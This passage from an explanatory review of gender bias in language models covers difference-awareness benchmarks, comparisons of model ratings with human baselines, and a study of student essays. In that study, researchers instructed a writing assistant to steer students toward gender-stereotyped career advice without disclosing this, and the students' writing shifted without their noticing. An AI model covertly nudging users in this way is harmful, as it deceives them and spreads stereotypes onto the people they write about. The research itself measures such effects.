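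The case for difference awareness is strongest for questions of fact. Four of the eight sets depend on value judgements, such as the view that an insult does more harm when it reinforces a stereotype about a disadvantaged group. People who want the same rule for everyone will reject some of those answers, and Wang and colleagues accept that users may choose only the sets that match their values. The scores also combine gender with race and religion, so they don't show how well the models handle gender alone.

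For some tasks, neither equal nor different treatment is the natural standard. The Turkish phrase "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". Wang and colleagues point to a translation program that offers both and lets the user choose.

### Comparing models with people

Another possible standard is the difference between women and men in real life. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, asked six models to play a hiring manager who had just hired "Candidate A". The models received only the candidate's sex and rated the candidate on a 100-item questionnaire in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese, 400 times for each sex.

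The researchers compared the results with a large international study in which people had answered the same items about themselves. They concentrated on emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The figures are effect sizes, the difference between the averages for women and men divided by the typical spread:

| Model and language | Model's ratings | People's self-ratings |
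|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Korean | 2.04 | 0.41 (South Korea) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English | 0.81 | 0.98 (United States) |
| Syn-Pro, Japanese | 0.54 | 0.47 (Japan) |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 0.11 | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.41 means that a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man about 61% of the time, and an effect size of 2.04 means that she does about 93% of the time.

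The choice of standard changes which model looks best. DeepSeek comes closest if the ideal is no difference, but if the ideal is to match the local population, Syn-Pro comes closest and DeepSeek understates the difference. Claude in Korean does badly by both standards. Claude's effect size in English was 1.49, so an English test would have underestimated the problem for a Korean employer.

Even a close match can include errors that cancel out. Syn-Pro exaggerated the difference in sentimentality (0.63 compared with 0.39 among people) and slightly reversed the difference in anxiety (−0.04 compared with 0.14).

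Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the models rated an imaginary stranger and the people rated themselves. The spread in people's ratings also reflects differences between individuals, while the spread in a model's ratings reflects differences between its repeated answers about the same stranger. A model whose answers vary little can therefore get a large effect size from a small difference, as can happen with WEAT. Choi and colleagues found the same broad pattern with other formulas, but they couldn't rule out that Gemini's narrow range of answers affected its results.

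A human baseline can help check whether a model exaggerates differences between groups, but it is a poor standard for deciding how to treat individuals. Even if women in a country describe themselves as more emotional on average, that average is weak evidence about a woman a hospital has just hired, and her manager would have no good reason to rate her by it.

### From a model's output to a student's essay

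Most downstream tests measure only the model's output, but whether that output harms anyone depends partly on what people do with it. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) went a step further and tested whether a biased writing assistant changes what students write.

In one study, 123 university students each wrote a career plan for an imaginary graduate. The graduates' biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote without AI, some had a neutral assistant, and some had one instructed to steer women and men towards stereotypical jobs without admitting it. Both assistants used Llama 3.3 70B. The students worked in a laboratory without access to other AI tools and didn't know the study was about gender.

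Before the students took part, the researchers had each assistant write 800 career plans by itself, to check that the instructions worked. A classifier then labelled each sentence as *agentic*, meaning that it describes ambition, independence or achievement, or *communal*, meaning that it describes warmth or cooperation. The table gives the average share of agentic sentences:

| Writer | About men | About women | Gap |
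|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant alone | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 |
| Biased assistant alone | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 |
| Students without AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 |
| Students with neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 |
| Students with biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 |

The biased instructions roughly halved the agentic share in the assistant's plans for women and barely changed it in the plans for men. The students' essays followed the same pattern to a lesser degree. The gap between women and men in their essays was about twice as large with the biased assistant as without AI, almost entirely because the students described women as less agentic.

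When giving career advice, 71% of students with the biased assistant recommended a job that fitted the stereotype for the graduate's gender, compared with 45% without AI and 39% with the neutral assistant. When asked in a survey, no student with either assistant reported noticing anything unusual about the suggestions.

Because the researchers assigned students to the groups at random, the result is good evidence that the biased assistant caused the difference. It doesn't show how much bias an ordinary assistant would pass on, because the researchers deliberately made this one much more biased than the neutral version. Each combination of assistant and gender had only about 20 students, and 72% of the participants were men.

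Hossain and colleagues suggest that the students may have internalised the stereotypes. An essay can't show this, because a student who reuses the assistant's suggestions produces the same text whether or not they believe the stereotypes. Hossain and colleagues also suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce stereotyping, but the evidence is weak. The difference in job advice between the neutral group and the group without AI could easily be due to chance, and the gap in wording narrowed mostly because essays about men were less agentic. Students with the neutral assistant also recommended male-dominated jobs to about 60% of both women and men, so equal treatment partly meant sending everyone towards the same kind of work.

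The students who wrote without AI already described men as more agentic, so even a neutral model wouldn't guarantee neutral writing. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which people kept writing stereotyped stories even when the model suggested words that contradicted the stereotype. They also cite a 2023 study in which neither a German writing assistant nor the students who used it showed significant gender bias.

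The graduates in these essays were imaginary, so nobody lost an opportunity. To find out whether biased advice leads to fewer jobs or lower pay for women, researchers would have to track which careers real students choose after using such an assistant.
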